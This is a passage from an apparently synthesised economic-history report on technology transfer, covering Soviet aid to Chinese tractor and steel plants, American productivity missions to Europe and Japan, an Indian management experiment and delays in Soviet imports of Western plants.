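Estimates of the number of experts vary widely. Zhang (2021), in *Foreign experts in the People's Republic of China*, puts the total at 12,155 by June 1960, including university teachers, doctors and advisers to ministries. Heblich and colleagues put it at 20,000, while the Soviet foreign ministry recorded only 5,092 technical personnel between 1952 and 1959. The number in China at any one time was much smaller. In 1958 it was 2,419, according to the Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958*.

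### A copy of Kharkiv at Luoyang

The tractor works at Luoyang, in central China, received drawings, machinery and training. *City of Red Tractors* (Khasnulina, 2023) traces its history from a 1953 agreement for a plant that would make 15,000 tractors a year. Harbin, in the north-east, had the best conditions for the plant but was close to the border, and the Korean War had only just ended. The Soviet experts preferred Zhengzhou, a bigger city. Chinese planners chose Luoyang because it was inland and surrounded by mountains, although it had almost no industry. They put a bearing factory and a mining-machinery factory nearby so that the district could carry out more of the production itself.

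Most of the design work took place in Kharkiv, in Soviet Ukraine. Albert Kahn's firm had designed Kharkiv's own tractor plant around 1930, and the designers copied several parts of it for Luoyang. They also chose the DT-54, a tractor that Soviet factories had been making since 1949, so nobody had to develop a new product and a new factory at the same time. But the DT-54 was too heavy for rice fields and could work only in China's wheat provinces.

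The training was far more thorough than at Stalingrad. Luoyang sent 131 people abroad, compared with Stalingrad's 36, although its planned output was less than a third of Stalingrad's. The first group of 108 began learning Russian around October 1955, many of them in Changchun, where they could also practise on the assembly line of a new vehicle factory. They left for the Soviet Union in August 1956. Each trainee spent a year in Kharkiv with an individual programme and supervisor, chosen using details of their skills that China had sent in advance. One trainee, Wang Jinke, learned the work well enough to finish a Soviet worker's quota on the assembly line so that the worker could go home to her sick child.

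Luoyang made its first tractor in 1958, five years after the agreement. By then the first trainees had returned. Khasnulina does not give annual output, so it is unclear how long the plant took to reach 15,000 tractors a year. Training also could not solve the electricity shortage, which forced many employees to work at night until at least the 1970s.

### Delays, and the withdrawal of July 1960

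Many projects fell behind schedule. Soviet factories had to make much of the machinery to order and often lacked the capacity. Factory fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of the equipment before it reached China. The experts were also late. Some of the machines were so new that the experts had to learn to run them before leaving, and they then had to wait for their interpreters to learn Chinese.

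China could do little to put the most promising plants first, because each machine was meant for a copy of a particular Soviet plant and each interpreter had learned the technical vocabulary of only one project. To avoid losing production, the new steel plants started up with old Chinese equipment and planned to replace it when the Soviet machines arrived.

Meanwhile the two governments were quarrelling over politics and ideology, and in mid-July 1960 the Soviet Union announced that it was recalling its experts. It gave them a month to leave, cancelled hundreds of agreements and contracts, and stopped deliveries of important equipment, according to the Chinese *People's Daily*, quoted by Taiwan Today. *Note, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1960), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, blamed the recall on Chinese dissatisfaction with the experts and disrespect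 towards them. In a message to the East German party, *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party* (1960), the Soviet leader put the number of specialists then in China at about 1,500 and complained that the Chinese were unhappy with them yet insisted that they stay. By the end of the year only 418 remained, by Zhang's count.

The experts took their technical papers with them. Chinese engineers still had the machines and could try to copy them, but they had lost access to whatever the experts had not yet taught them.

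### Three copies of one furnace

Planners wanted the steel projects at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan each to have a copy of the blast-furnace plant at the Red October works in what is now Volgograd. When the furnaces fell behind schedule, Chinese engineers brought in old, unused electric furnaces from around Qingdao, on the coast, and started production with those.

The Soviet Union shipped the furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan in 1957. Soon afterwards, a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. Soviet officials promised to build another but had not done so before the Sino-Soviet split. A team of experts reached China in 1958, after delays in learning the new design and training interpreters. The team taught the workers at Baotou and was due to go to Tangshan next when Moscow recalled it.

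Gardner Clark, who studied the Soviet and Chinese steel industries for decades, saw the results in the early 1960s. At Baotou he found systematic quality control throughout the process and high-quality steel. Tangshan had the same modern equipment, but its workers copied Soviet designs without understanding them and produced flawed steel and an enormous amount of scrap. Taiyuan looked new from a distance but still used the old equipment inside.

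If the fire had destroyed a different furnace, or if the team had gone to Tangshan first, the three plants might have ranked in a different order. Still, these are one visitor's impressions, and the plants may have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their managers.

### Following 304 plants for 40 years

Giorcelli and Li made the same comparison across all 304 steel plants in the programme's 20 steel projects. They used annual reports that China's Steel Association compiled on each plant from 1949 to 2000, and recorded what each had received from the Soviet Union before the split. They then estimated:

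log(output) = plant effect + year effect + β × equipment + γ × training

β and γ can take a different value in each year, from five years before the Soviet transfer to 40 years after it. For a plant that received nothing, years are counted relative to the date its transfer was due. The plant and year effects serve the same purpose as the enterprise and year effects in the Karelian study. Every plant with training also had the equipment, so γ measures what training added beyond the equipment alone.

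| Received by the time of the split | Plants | Output after 20 years | Output after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and training | 98 | 19 percent above plants with equipment only | 49 percent above plants with equipment only |
| Equipment only | 91 | No clear difference from plants with neither | No clear difference from plants with neither |
| Neither | 115 | Baseline | Baseline |

The new machines alone made no significant difference to output for the first two years, probably because the operators struggled to use them. The advantage then grew to 12 percent by the seventh year before it began to shrink. Plants that also received training produced 8 percent more after two years than those that received only equipment, and the gap kept widening. Total factor productivity followed a similar course, with an extra gain of 46 percent after 40 years. Trained plants did not use significantly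 more workers, coke or iron, so they were getting more steel from similar inputs.

The estimated life of the Soviet machinery was also twenty years, according to an earlier summary by Giorcelli and Li. The machines raised output while they were fairly new, but the equipment-only plants failed to replace them with something better. These plants had Soviet blueprints as well as machines, so a lack of documents does not explain the failure.

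For someone planning a fast ramp-up, the early figures matter more than the later ones. An 8 percent gain after two years is useful, but most of the benefit from training came long after an ordinary start-up would have ended. The estimates also don't directly measure how long each plant took to reach its rated capacity.

### What the trained plants did differently

Some of the gains came from simple changes in routine. Soviet experts introduced systematic sampling of the molten iron, which cut the time to determine its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two. Workers could then correct a bad batch while they were still making it. After 20 years, plants that had received training scrapped about 16 percent less output than those that had received only equipment, and customers rejected less of their delivered output.

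The experts also taught engineers to service machines before they broke. After 20 years, the share of maintenance work that was preventive was about 30 percentage points higher at plants that had received the training.

Larger differences appeared when the Soviet technology became outdated. In the 1960s steelmakers elsewhere were adopting the basic oxygen process, in which oxygen blown through molten iron burns off the carbon. They were also developing continuous casting, which solidifies molten steel directly into slabs or billets instead of pouring it into separate moulds. Twenty years after the transfer, trained plants were 65 percentage points more likely than equipment-only plants to use the basic oxygen process and 78 points more likely to use continuous casting. The equipment-only plants were no more likely to use either than plants that had received nothing.

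Lack of money does not explain this difference. The state let the plants keep 7 to 16 percent of their profits, or roughly 8 to 18 million yuan a year on average, and the share did not differ systematically between the three groups. According to the history of the Anshan steelworks, developing the oxygen process cost about 26 million yuan and making a continuous casting furnace about 44 million. Even a plant that kept only 8 million yuan a year could have saved enough for the furnace in about six years. The trained plants had more people who could choose and develop such a project, because Soviet training had encouraged them to set up research laboratories. They also ran their own schools for technicians, which were especially valuable during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–1976, when most advanced education stopped.

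After China opened to trade in 1978, the plants that had received training bought less foreign machinery to replace their own than the equipment-only plants did, and about 20 percent more to use alongside it. They also exported about 34 percent more steel to the West.

Some of the know-how spread to other firms. The programme included 684 supporting plants that were not eligible for Soviet equipment or training. Those with supply links to a trained steel plant produced about 20 percent more after the transfer than those linked to an equipment-only plant, and their productivity rose by a similar amount. Trained plants offered courses to engineers and technicians from related plants, which probably explains part of the gain. Equipment alone raised the output of linked plants by about 10 percent but did not improve their productivity.

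### Were the delays really accidental?

The estimates would be misleading if the Soviet Union had sent its experts first to the plants most likely to succeed. To test for this, Giorcelli and Li compared the three groups of plants. Plants in each group were due to receive equipment worth $189 million to $193 million on average, and the average planned arrival dates of their experts differed by at most about seven months. The groups had similar numbers of workers and engineers and were similarly far from coal. Their output and productivity followed the same trend in the five years before the transfer was due.

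The results do not depend much on Anshan, China's best-known steelworks, which was rebuilt after the Soviet army stripped it in 1945 and received extensive training. They hardly changed when Giorcelli and Li left out all of Manchuria, including Anshan. They also stayed similar when Giorcelli and Li controlled for which Soviet factory each plant copied, so the result does not simply reflect designs that were easier to build and therefore arrived earlier. Nor did the trained plants later receive more loans, better supplies or better-connected local officials.

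These tests can only check for differences that were recorded. According to the Business History Conference's *Industrial Policy and the Sino-Soviet Alliance from Transnational Perspectives*, Soviet-bloc planners wanted to sell equipment to China while preventing it from catching up. The estimated effect of training is too low if they kept experts away from the most promising plants, and too high if Soviet engineers preferred plants they expected to succeed. The 304 plants also belonged to only 20 projects, so one late team could affect many plants at once. The uncertainty estimates allow for this, but there were fewer independent chance events than the number of plants suggests.

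A smaller problem is that nine of the plants counted as trained were still receiving instruction when the experts left. They had already completed 32 to 35 of the planned 36 months, so it seems reasonable to include them.

### Can the production figures be trusted?

China was a command economy until the 1980s, so managers had a reason to exaggerate output to meet their targets, but this could explain the result only if the exaggeration was greater at the trained plants and kept growing for 40 years. If every manager had added 10 percent, the percentage gaps between the groups would not have changed. The Steel Association's reports were for internal use, other firms in the industry checked them, and customers could compare them with the steel they received. After the Sino-Soviet split, the government also had little reason to overstate the results of Soviet help.

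Maintenance and scrap figures deserve more caution because supervisors who had studied statistical methods may have kept fuller records. The evidence on new technology is stronger because it came from separate ministry archives. Export figures are hard to fabricate because foreign customers had to pay for the goods.

In the year before the transfer, average output was almost identical across the three groups of plants and varied by only 3 or 4 percent within each group, even though the value of the equipment they expected varied enormously. Giorcelli and Li suggest that output was so similar because the plants all used the same old Chinese equipment. The published table also puts output at about 600 million tons per plant, which is more steel than the whole world then made in a year. A mistaken unit would not affect the percentage gains, but so little variation is surprising for 304 plants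 on 20 sites. The data and code are public, so other researchers can check them.

Results from other industries point the same way. Among all the 156 Projects, firms that received training as well as equipment produced 42 percent more value added in 1985 than those that received only equipment, and 52 percent more between 1998 and 2013. Most of these firms have no earlier figures, so it is impossible to check whether the two groups started out equal. There is good evidence that training had a large and lasting effect, but its exact size is less certain.

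### Why the surrounding counties fell behind

A successful plant did not guarantee a successful local economy. Heblich and colleagues matched 98 counties that had one of the 156 Projects in or near them with 98 similar counties that did not. They matched the counties on population, transport, access to coal and ore, and early industry.

Planners may have chosen places with better or worse prospects, so Heblich and colleagues used the threat of air raids to predict which counties received a plant. In the early 1950s Chinese generals wanted the factories out of reach of American and Taiwanese bombers. Soviet and North Korean air bases made nearby parts of China safer, until the Sino-Soviet split turned the Soviet bases into a threat. A county could therefore have been a good site in 1953 for a reason that no longer applied after 1960. They controlled for each county's vulnerability to air raids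 in 1964 so that the prediction relied on this temporary advantage.

In 1982 output per person was about 80 percent higher in the host counties than in the comparison counties, and the share of workers in industry was 22 percentage points higher. By 2010 output per person in the host counties was almost 20 percent lower than in the comparison counties, and the share of workers in industry was 6 points lower.

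The Soviet-aided plants themselves mostly remained productive, but the other manufacturers around them were about a quarter less productive than similar firms elsewhere and applied for far fewer patents. Firms that supplied a big plant or bought from it could make comfortable profits without developing anything new. These firms accounted for almost 10 percent of local manufacturing output, compared with about 6 percent for similar firms in the comparison counties. The rest of local production was scattered, with few other clusters of related firms. Graduates in the host counties were also less likely to run businesses, partly because potential entrepreneurs had left for other provinces.

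Geography could also explain the pattern, since many of the plants were in the north and the export boom after 1978 was strongest in the south. But the pattern held when Heblich and colleagues excluded southern China or the coastal provinces, and when they controlled for the decline of state-owned firms. This makes geography a less likely explanation, though a method based on the position of air bases cannot rule it out completely.

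These findings are compatible with the steel results because the two studies made different comparisons. Giorcelli and Li compared aided plants with one another, while Heblich and colleagues compared places with and without such plants. Suppose output per person is 100 in counties without a plant, 85 in those with a trained plant and 75 in those with an equipment-only plant. Training then appears beneficial even though hosting a plant appears harmful. The plants were also too small to determine local output on their own. They produced about 2 percent of their county's value added on average, so even a 50 percent rise in a plant's output would add only 1 percent to the local total.

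Suppliers to trained plants did better than suppliers to other aided plants, but firms in the aided plants' supply chains still tended to do worse than similar firms in counties without a plant. Heblich and colleagues also found that the local decline varied little with how complete the Soviet transfer had been. These results are hard to reconcile, but training may have helped the plants' suppliers without doing much for the rest of the county.

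### Carrying on without the Soviet experts

Chinese engineers had begun to take over some of the design work before the break. In May 1958 China asked for help with 48 more projects, but it wanted Soviet organisations to design and build only four of them entirely. An agreement that August covered 47 plants. According to *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, a Soviet account, it included workshop designs that China could reuse and specialists to help install the equipment.

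Sixty-three of the later projects were completed, and China abandoned 35 because of the split. Some of the original 156 Projects were also unfinished in 1960, but all but two of those China completed were ready by 1962. Finishing a plant was easier than reproducing its machinery. Steel plants still waiting for Soviet equipment had to keep their old machines, and their output stayed mostly flat.

The nuclear weapons programme shows what a partly trained group could do with enough priority. In June 1959 Khrushchev withdrew a promise to give China a model atomic bomb, and by August 1960 all the Soviet specialists had left the programme. The historians Shen and Xia nevertheless conclude that Soviet help had laid the programme's foundation. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Like the Tu-4 bomber, the programme had a priority that few ordinary factories could expect.

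According to Zhang, China bought 84 sets of equipment and technologies from ten Western countries, including Japan, in the early 1960s for industries such as petroleum, chemicals and metallurgy. These purchases complicate Giorcelli and Li's account, in which a Western embargo left China almost wholly dependent on its own resources until 1978.

Changing suppliers also brought back the shortage of interpreters. In the 1950s China had expanded the teaching of Russian and closed or merged most university English departments, so it had few people who could work with the new suppliers. In October 1964 the government approved a plan to have as many students learning English as learning Russian by 1970.

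## Moving management methods: productivity missions and study tours

Some of the routines that Soviet experts taught in Chinese steel plants came from American factories. In the same years, the United States taught its management methods directly by inviting people from Western Europe and Japan to tour its plants. These productivity missions were meant to increase output from existing factories, often with few new machines.

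After the Second World War, manufacturing productivity in Europe and Japan was between a third and a half of the American level, according to *US-Japanese Knowledge Transfer Program in the Aftermath of WWII* (Giorcelli, Higuchi and colleagues, 2025). American officials studied more than 200 factories in five European countries and found many engineers unfamiliar with power hand tools, standardisation and time-and-motion study, which breaks a job into movements and times each one. James Silberman, who led the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' work on productivity, concluded in 1949 that poor management was a bigger problem than war damage.

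### What a mission did

The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Western Europe, paid for most of the European missions. Giorcelli (2023), in *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US*, describes a typical one:

1. The organisers put together a team of 15 to 20 people from one narrowly defined industry. They chose American plants whose products would sell in Europe and whose scale the visitors might reach in ten years.
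2. The team usually spent about a week on orientation and basic English.
3. It then toured for four to six weeks with a project manager, a secretary and an interpreter. Each week had three days of plant visits and three of travelling and writing. The hosts showed their current methods, but sometimes held back their latest developments.
4. Afterwards the team wrote a technical report with blueprints, flow diagrams, photographs and figures for machine downtime and output per workstation.
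5. For up to three years, American experts visited the firms that had taken part and offered technical help.

The hardest part was applying the methods back home. A foundry manager might have seen castings move along rollers in Ohio, while his own men carried them by hand. He could easily buy rollers, but he would also have to rearrange the machines, persuade the foreman to release castings in a steady flow and find other work for the men who had carried them.

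About 24,000 Europeans went on some 1,500 tours, the core of a technical assistance effort that cost about $300 million, or 1.5 percent of American aid under the plan. Many firms reported productivity gains of 25 percent within a year of a team's return, with almost no new equipment. A French government report put annual productivity growth at 5 to 6 percent between 1952 and 1958, up from 1 percent between 1946 and 1951. But nobody had set up a comparison group, and France was recovering from the war anyway.

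### Half a million British reports

Britain sent the first missions. The Anglo-American Council on Productivity, founded in 1948, sent 66 teams with about 950 members in total. A typical industry team had five managers, five technicians and five workers. According to Hansard (1952), the record of Parliament, teams leaving in 1952 studied subjects including plant maintenance, plastics moulding, heavy chemicals and the use of milk. Teams commonly recommended making fewer varieties of each product in longer runs, moving materials mechanically and tracking costs more closely.

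Giorcelli and colleagues put the council's total cost at $230,000, of which the American government paid 59 percent. The total works out to only about $240 per traveller, which looks too low to cover several weeks across the Atlantic.

The government told Parliament that every team had published a report, the last in September 1954 (Hansard, 1957). About 500,000 copies circulated in Britain, or roughly 7,600 per team. These figures don't measure how many readers changed anything. In 1966 an MP asked for new teams because American workers were still producing two to three times as much as British ones (Hansard, 1966). The prime minister, Harold Wilson, saw no advantage in new teams. The reports had clearly not closed the gap, but that doesn't prove the missions failed, since American factories had been improving too.

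The disappointing results have several explanations. A dissertation, *The Anglo-American Council on Productivity*, puts much of the blame for Britain's industrial problems on owner-managers in craft-oriented industries. A newsreel commentary, Learning on Screen's *Anglo-U.S. Plan Aids Production*, admitted that the council had got off to a bad start because people resented the suggestion that Americans could do everything better.

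Unions could resist time study or smaller crews if their members expected to lose jobs. It is hard to tell how much this mattered in Britain, where workers made up a third of a typical team. The cooperative attitude of British unions surprised Kohei Goshi, a Japanese business leader who visited in 1953.

No manager or union alone could solve the problem of market size. European firms had long made small batches for small, protected home markets. A firm that sells 20,000 kettles a year in eight patterns cannot copy a plant that makes one pattern for months at a time.

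In other cases the advice was not new. When the steel team toured America in 1951, people had been urging British steelmakers to concentrate production in fewer works since 1916. But after the war steelmakers could sell whatever they made, and the country needed exports quickly, so they mostly patched up old plants.

### Italy's accidental experiment

The best evidence on the missions comes from Italy, where Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, compared firms that took part with similar firms that had wanted to but did not. In 1951, manufacturers with 10 to 250 employees in five regions could apply to send managers to the United States, buy American machines with a subsidised loan, or do both. Of 6,065 eligible firms, 3,624 applied, and officials rejected only 30.

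The Korean War then drew money away, and in December 1951, after the applications had been approved, the United States cut the budget and limited the programme to one province in each region: Monza, Vicenza, Pisa, Salerno and Palermo. In the end, 146 firms sent managers, 233 bought machines and 386 did both. The approved firms in the other provinces got nothing, which made them a natural comparison group. Officials had picked provinces typical of their regions, and before the cut the two groups of firms were similar in size, sales and productivity and had followed similar trends.

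According to Giorcelli's 2016 draft, managers went for 8 to 12 weeks, longer than on most European tours. They spent three days a week working beside American colleagues in five or six firms, and another three in classes and meetings. They studied machine maintenance, production planning, staff training and marketing. A manager from a wool mill near Vicenza noticed that Italian workers took twice as many hours as Americans to do half as much work.

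American machines could be far better than European ones. An American bottle washer cleaned up to 200 bottles a minute, while a European one took three minutes to clean 50. Firms that bought machines could also send engineers and technicians to the United States for four to seven weeks to see the equipment running. These firms were taught how to operate the machines but did not receive the management course.

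### What the trips and the machines each added

Giorcelli collected the firms' balance sheets and estimated the effect on each of the three groups year by year, using the same kind of equation as the study of Chinese steel plants. Productivity here is total factor productivity measured from revenue. The table shows the estimates from Giorcelli's online appendix, converted into percentages.

| Years after the transfer | Management trips only | Machines only | Both |
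|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 percent | 2 percent (not clearly above zero) | 22 percent |
| 5 | 24 percent | 8 percent | 41 percent |
| 10 | 35 percent | 12 percent | 65 percent |
| 15 | 51 percent | 11 percent | 91 percent |

The published figures for management trips are slightly lower, at 15 percent after one year and 49.3 percent after 15, according to Giorcelli's summary for ProMarket. After 15 years, 90 percent of the firms that sent managers were still in business, compared with 68 percent of their comparison group. The table probably understates the benefit because it covers only firms that lasted all 15 years, which excludes the weakest comparison firms.

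The gains from machines stopped growing after about ten years, much as they did in the Chinese plants that received only equipment. However, the average loan request was less than 15 percent of a firm's capital stock, so a firm that replaced most of its equipment might have gained more.

Firms that received both gained 91 percent, as the table shows, while the separate gains of 51 and 11 percent would combine to only about 68 percent. But firms chose what to apply for, and those that applied for both were larger and more productive from the start. When Giorcelli reweighted the groups to make them more alike, the extra gain from combining the two was 12.1 percent over 15 years. Reweighting can only correct for recorded differences, so this result is less certain than the comparison within each group.

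Revenue can also rise because a firm charges more. Adjusting for estimated changes in profit margins made the long-run effects smaller but did not change the pattern over time. Another weakness is that all the participating firms were in five provinces, so a local boom in one province could have affected many firms at once.

### Why the gains grew and the neighbours did not copy

More than 90 percent of the firms that sent managers adopted the American practices within three years and were still using them 15 years later, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*. They serviced their machines regularly, tracked sales and orders, and ran classes for their staff. Better results made it easier to borrow, and the firms opened more plants and hired professional managers. The 15-year figure therefore includes the effects of later investment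 that early success made possible. For planning a ramp-up, the first-year gain of about 15 percent is a better guide.

Less productive firms gained most from the management trips, while the machines mainly helped firms that were already more productive. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity, since a firm that cannot keep its old machines running is unlikely to get much from advanced ones.

Firms that had not taken part hardly benefited. They may not have known what the participants were doing, or may have attributed the participants' success to something else. The participants had no reason to explain their methods to competitors, and few people took them to other firms by changing jobs. Of the managers who went to America, 88 percent were still at the same firm 15 years later.

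The Italian results don't show what a tour achieves on its own, because American experts kept visiting the firms for three years to give advice and check whether the new practices were in use. Most readers of the British reports had neither gone on a tour nor received such visits.

### Training supervisors, in America and Japan

Much of what the visitors learned came from Training Within Industry, a programme the American government had run for war suppliers between 1940 and 1945. Its instructors went into plants and taught supervisors three modules. Job Instruction covered setting standard procedures and teaching them. A supervisor learned to split a job into steps, demonstrate it, watch the worker try it and come back later to check. Job Relations covered managing and motivating people, and Job Methods covered improving how they did their work.

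*The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2022) followed all 11,575 firms that applied, relying on an allocation of instructors that was close to random. Sales at trained firms rose by 5.3 percent in the first year and 21.7 percent after eight years, and were still 16 percent higher after ten. A later comment with the same title reproduced the main findings. Training in human resources had the largest effect, according to *Not All Management Training Is Created Equal* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2019). Although these firms were American, they still needed instructors to teach them the American methods in use around them.

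Japan combined the same methods with study tours. Goshi helped found the Japan Productivity Center in 1955, after the country's main business federation had declined to lead the effort because it associated American support with weapons production. In the first half of that year, Japanese contributors, mostly private firms, provided $300,000–360,000, and the United States matched it. By 1961, when American funding ended, 3,986 people had gone on 393 trips, 48 of them to Europe. Each participating firm paid $1,100.

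The teams had about ten members, fewer than the European ones, and prepared for about three months before travelling for two to six weeks. About half the travellers were executives and most of the rest were middle managers. Some teams studied an industry and others a subject such as strategy or labour relations, unlike the Japanese steel engineers who went to Austria to examine a single process.

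One American aim was to keep Soviet influence out of Japan's unions, according to Shimada (2018) in *生産性向上のアメリカ対日援助の戦略と労働組合、アジアへの展開*. The two main union federations stayed away at first, but one joined in September 1955 after the centre promised to expand employment, consult labour and share the gains fairly. Union members then made up 10 to 20 percent of the travellers until American funding ended.

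Giorcelli and colleagues matched 143 listed companies that took part in the tours with similar ones that did not. By 1976 the participants employed about 34 percent more people and sold about 29 percent more than the matched companies, but their sales per worker were no higher. The result is only suggestive, because the companies had chosen to take part and large listed firms may have had less to learn than the small Italian ones. It does not support the idea that the tours alone made Japanese factories efficient.

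Their longer-term influence is harder to measure. Over decades, Japanese firms adapted Training Within Industry to scarce materials, close teamwork and long-term employment. In a 2025 column, Giorcelli and colleagues count it among the roots of lean production, Toyota's method of working with little stock and constant small improvements.

### A randomised check in Indian mills

None of these programmes chose at random who would receive help. *Does Management Matter?*, by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, reports an experiment that did, covering 28 plants in 17 large Indian textile firms, which averaged 270 employees each. Consultants first diagnosed how the plants were run, then gave the chosen plants four months of free help, according to a 2011 policy brief by Bloom. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year as quality improved and inventories fell. The gain is close to the first-year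 figure for the Italian management trips, although the Indian managers had not gone abroad.

Bloom and colleagues found that many of the owners did not know the practices existed or what they were worth. Weak competition had let badly managed firms stay in business.

The follow-up, *Do Management Interventions Last?*, revisited the plants in 2017, nine years after the experiment began. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still better managed and performed better than the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm and few to other firms, as in Italy. The paper lists manager turnover and directors' lack of time among the most common reasons for dropping a practice. Turnover may also help explain why the Italian firms, which kept nearly all their American-trained managers, retained more of what they had learned.

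### What a visitor can see and what takes practice

On a tour, visitors can see how a plant arranges its machines, how materials move between them, how many workers stand at each one and how many product varieties the line makes. An engineer with photographs and a floor plan can copy most of this.

Maintenance is harder to learn from a single visit. A visitor can photograph the inspection schedule, but the schedule works only if operators report small faults, mechanics record what they find and a production manager agrees to stop a machine that is still running. Production planning, quality control and the training of supervisors also depend on people repeating the same routines every week. An instructor who returns regularly can notice when an inspection has been missed and ask why.

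Consultants can also help firms in groups. In a trial with 159 Colombian car-parts firms, group consulting improved management practices about as much as individual consulting did, and cost about $10,000 per firm, a third of the price.

A new plant can use both methods at different stages. A tour is most useful before the layout is final, when a machine can still be moved by changing a drawing. Consultants or experienced supervisors are more useful from the first weeks of production, when operators are forming their habits. In the earlier example of an 18-month start-up, four months of such help would fit within the first half.

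## Bringing an imported plant to full output and repeating it: Soviet industry, 1960s–1980s

Between 1959 and 1963, the Soviet Union bought at least 50 complete chemical plants to make products new to Soviet industry, according to *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*. Imports of Western equipment then grew rapidly in the 1970s. The country had far more industrial experience than in 1928–1933, when it bought its first large group of Western plants, but the new plants were slow to reach full output, and Soviet industry rarely managed to build more of them by itself.

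### Six stages of a purchase

The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984), a secret assessment at the time, divides the purchase and use of Western equipment into six stages:

1. Discovery: somebody in a Soviet plant or ministry learns that the equipment exists.
2. Funding: the plant applies for foreign currency and has to show that no Soviet supplier can meet its needs.
3. Negotiation: a foreign trade organisation, a state agency separate from the plant, deals with Western suppliers.
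4. Delivery, installation and first use.
5. Assimilation: the plant masters the equipment and brings it up to rated capacity.
6. Diffusion: other plants adopt the technology, usually after Soviet factories learn to make the equipment.

The first five stages cover the same ground as the earlier formula for a plant's time to full output, with assimilation corresponding to start-up.

### How long a chemical plant took

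The economists Philip Hanson and Malcolm Hill surveyed 31 chemical projects in the late 1970s. The CIA reported their average times in years:

| Period | Soviet Union | West |
|---|---|---|
| From first inquiry to the end of negotiations | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| From the end of negotiations to first production | 5.2 | 2.3–3.0 |
| Total | 6.7 | 3.1–3.8 |

Slow negotiation explains only 0.7 years of the difference. The other 2.2 to 2.9 years came after the two sides had agreed, during delivery, construction and installation. Soviet construction was slow whether or not the technology was foreign. In the 1970s, Soviet sources estimated that a new enterprise took five to seven years to go from initial design to full capacity, compared with two to three in the West.

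The survey also leaves out the time from first production to rated capacity, which the CIA reports was often 50 percent longer than Soviet planners considered normal. According to the notes to *The Influence of the Soviet Economic System on Technological Performance*, Soviet researchers found in 1977 that, in most industries they examined, 40 to 60 percent of the growth in output between 1971 and 1975 came from capacity that had opened before 1971. They concluded that plans systematically understated how long assimilation took.

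The CIA compared these times with an average of 15 years for technology that the Soviet chemical industry developed itself, a figure from a separate survey of 132 projects. The gap of more than eight years overstates the time saved by importing, because the 15 years run from the start of research to normal-capacity operation, while the 6.7 years run from an inquiry about a finished technology to first production. If funding took another 18 months and start-up two years, an import would take about 10 years and the saving would be closer to five. That saving applies only to the first plant, because a second plant using a Soviet process would not have to repeat the research.

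The CIA was writing for a government that was debating which exports to allow, and its text sometimes makes Soviet performance sound worse than its figures show. It says that Soviet chemical projects took two to three times as long as Western ones, but the times in its table give a ratio of about 1.8 to 2.2. The survey evidence came from Western suppliers. *Soviet assimilation of Western technology* (Hanson and Hill, 1979), for example, surveyed British exporters. Suppliers knew when they had signed contracts and shipped equipment, but they saw less of what happened inside the plants and may have been inclined to blame the customer.

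Research that did not depend on exporters also found long delays. Martens (1991) randomly sampled Soviet inventions and found that putting one to use took an average of 3.7 years in the late 1960s and 3.5 years in the late 1970s. Hanson's data on the chemical projects showed no improvement over 20 years, even though Soviet buyers kept dealing with the same Western firms.

### Why the equipment waited

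No single organisation was responsible for an import from beginning to end. An order could need 18 signatures, and the trade officials who negotiated it often knew little about the plant. They settled technical and commercial questions one after the other, whereas a buyer whose own engineers took part in the negotiations could have settled them together. Mistakes could go uncorrected. For example, the Kama River truck plant received an expensive automated furnace that its foundry managers had not requested and could not use, and nobody ever installed it.

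The authorities also restricted contact with suppliers. At Kama they limited suppliers' visits and withheld drawings of the buildings where the equipment would stand. To make up for this, Soviet buyers demanded enormous quantities of documents. One company's proposal filled a box of about 36 cubic feet. But suppliers wrote many manuals expecting their own staff to help the customer. When the Soviet Union imported an IBM information system in 1974, it refused IBM's offer of help and relied on the written instructions, and the system never worked well.

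Soviet enterprises paid only a very small charge for capital, so idle machinery did little harm to their accounts. By comparison, a Western owner who leaves a $10 million machine in its crate for two years loses about $1.7 million at 8 percent interest. Soviet construction organisations also gained more from starting a project than from finishing one. In 1979 inspectors checked 45 petrochemical complexes and found equipment lying unprotected at 24 of them. Some plants reportedly had to wait until 80 percent of their equipment had arrived before they could install any of it.

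Output targets discouraged managers from stopping production to install or adjust new machines. Suppose a plant with a target of 100,000 tonnes loses 10,000 tonnes of output while it replaces a production line. The manager misses the target and loses the bonus. If the new line raises output to 115,000 tonnes the following year, the manager earns a bonus that year, but planners may then make 115,000 tonnes the new target. Some managers ran new plants below their best rate so that planners would not raise the target.

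Hanson explains in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* that managers asked for imports despite these incentives because they often had no choice about raising output or introducing a new product, and Western suppliers were more reliable than Soviet ones. Once planners had approved a purchase, the plan included the money for it, but foreign currency was scarce and planners rationed it. Buyers often economised on spare parts, so a broken component could stop a machine for months. At one gold-mining enterprise, half of the 50 Western bulldozers stood idle for lack of parts.

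### Sectors that moved faster

Defence and energy projects often avoided these delays because senior officials intervened. They let the plant take part in negotiations, approved foreign currency promptly and made sure deliveries arrived on time. Each measure removed a particular delay, which suggests that the ordinary rules, and not only a lack of skill, slowed civilian projects.

Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, found that the Soviet Union learned most from foreign technology in fields where its own engineers were already strong, especially military ones, and least in the lagging civilian industries that received most of the imports. The Pentagon's research agency paid for the study, so it also had a Cold War purpose, but Gustafson used the findings to argue for caution about extending export controls. In Gustafson's view, the Soviet system's own obstacles were greater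 than any that an embargo could impose.

Even high-priority projects could run late. In 1978 the Soviet Union ordered French equipment to increase the flow from 1,800 wells at Samotlor, its largest oilfield. The work was due to finish in 1985 but fell a year or two behind. Meanwhile, the share of water in the oil rose above the level at which the equipment was best used, so some of the benefit may have been permanently lost.

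### The Fiat plant at Togliatti

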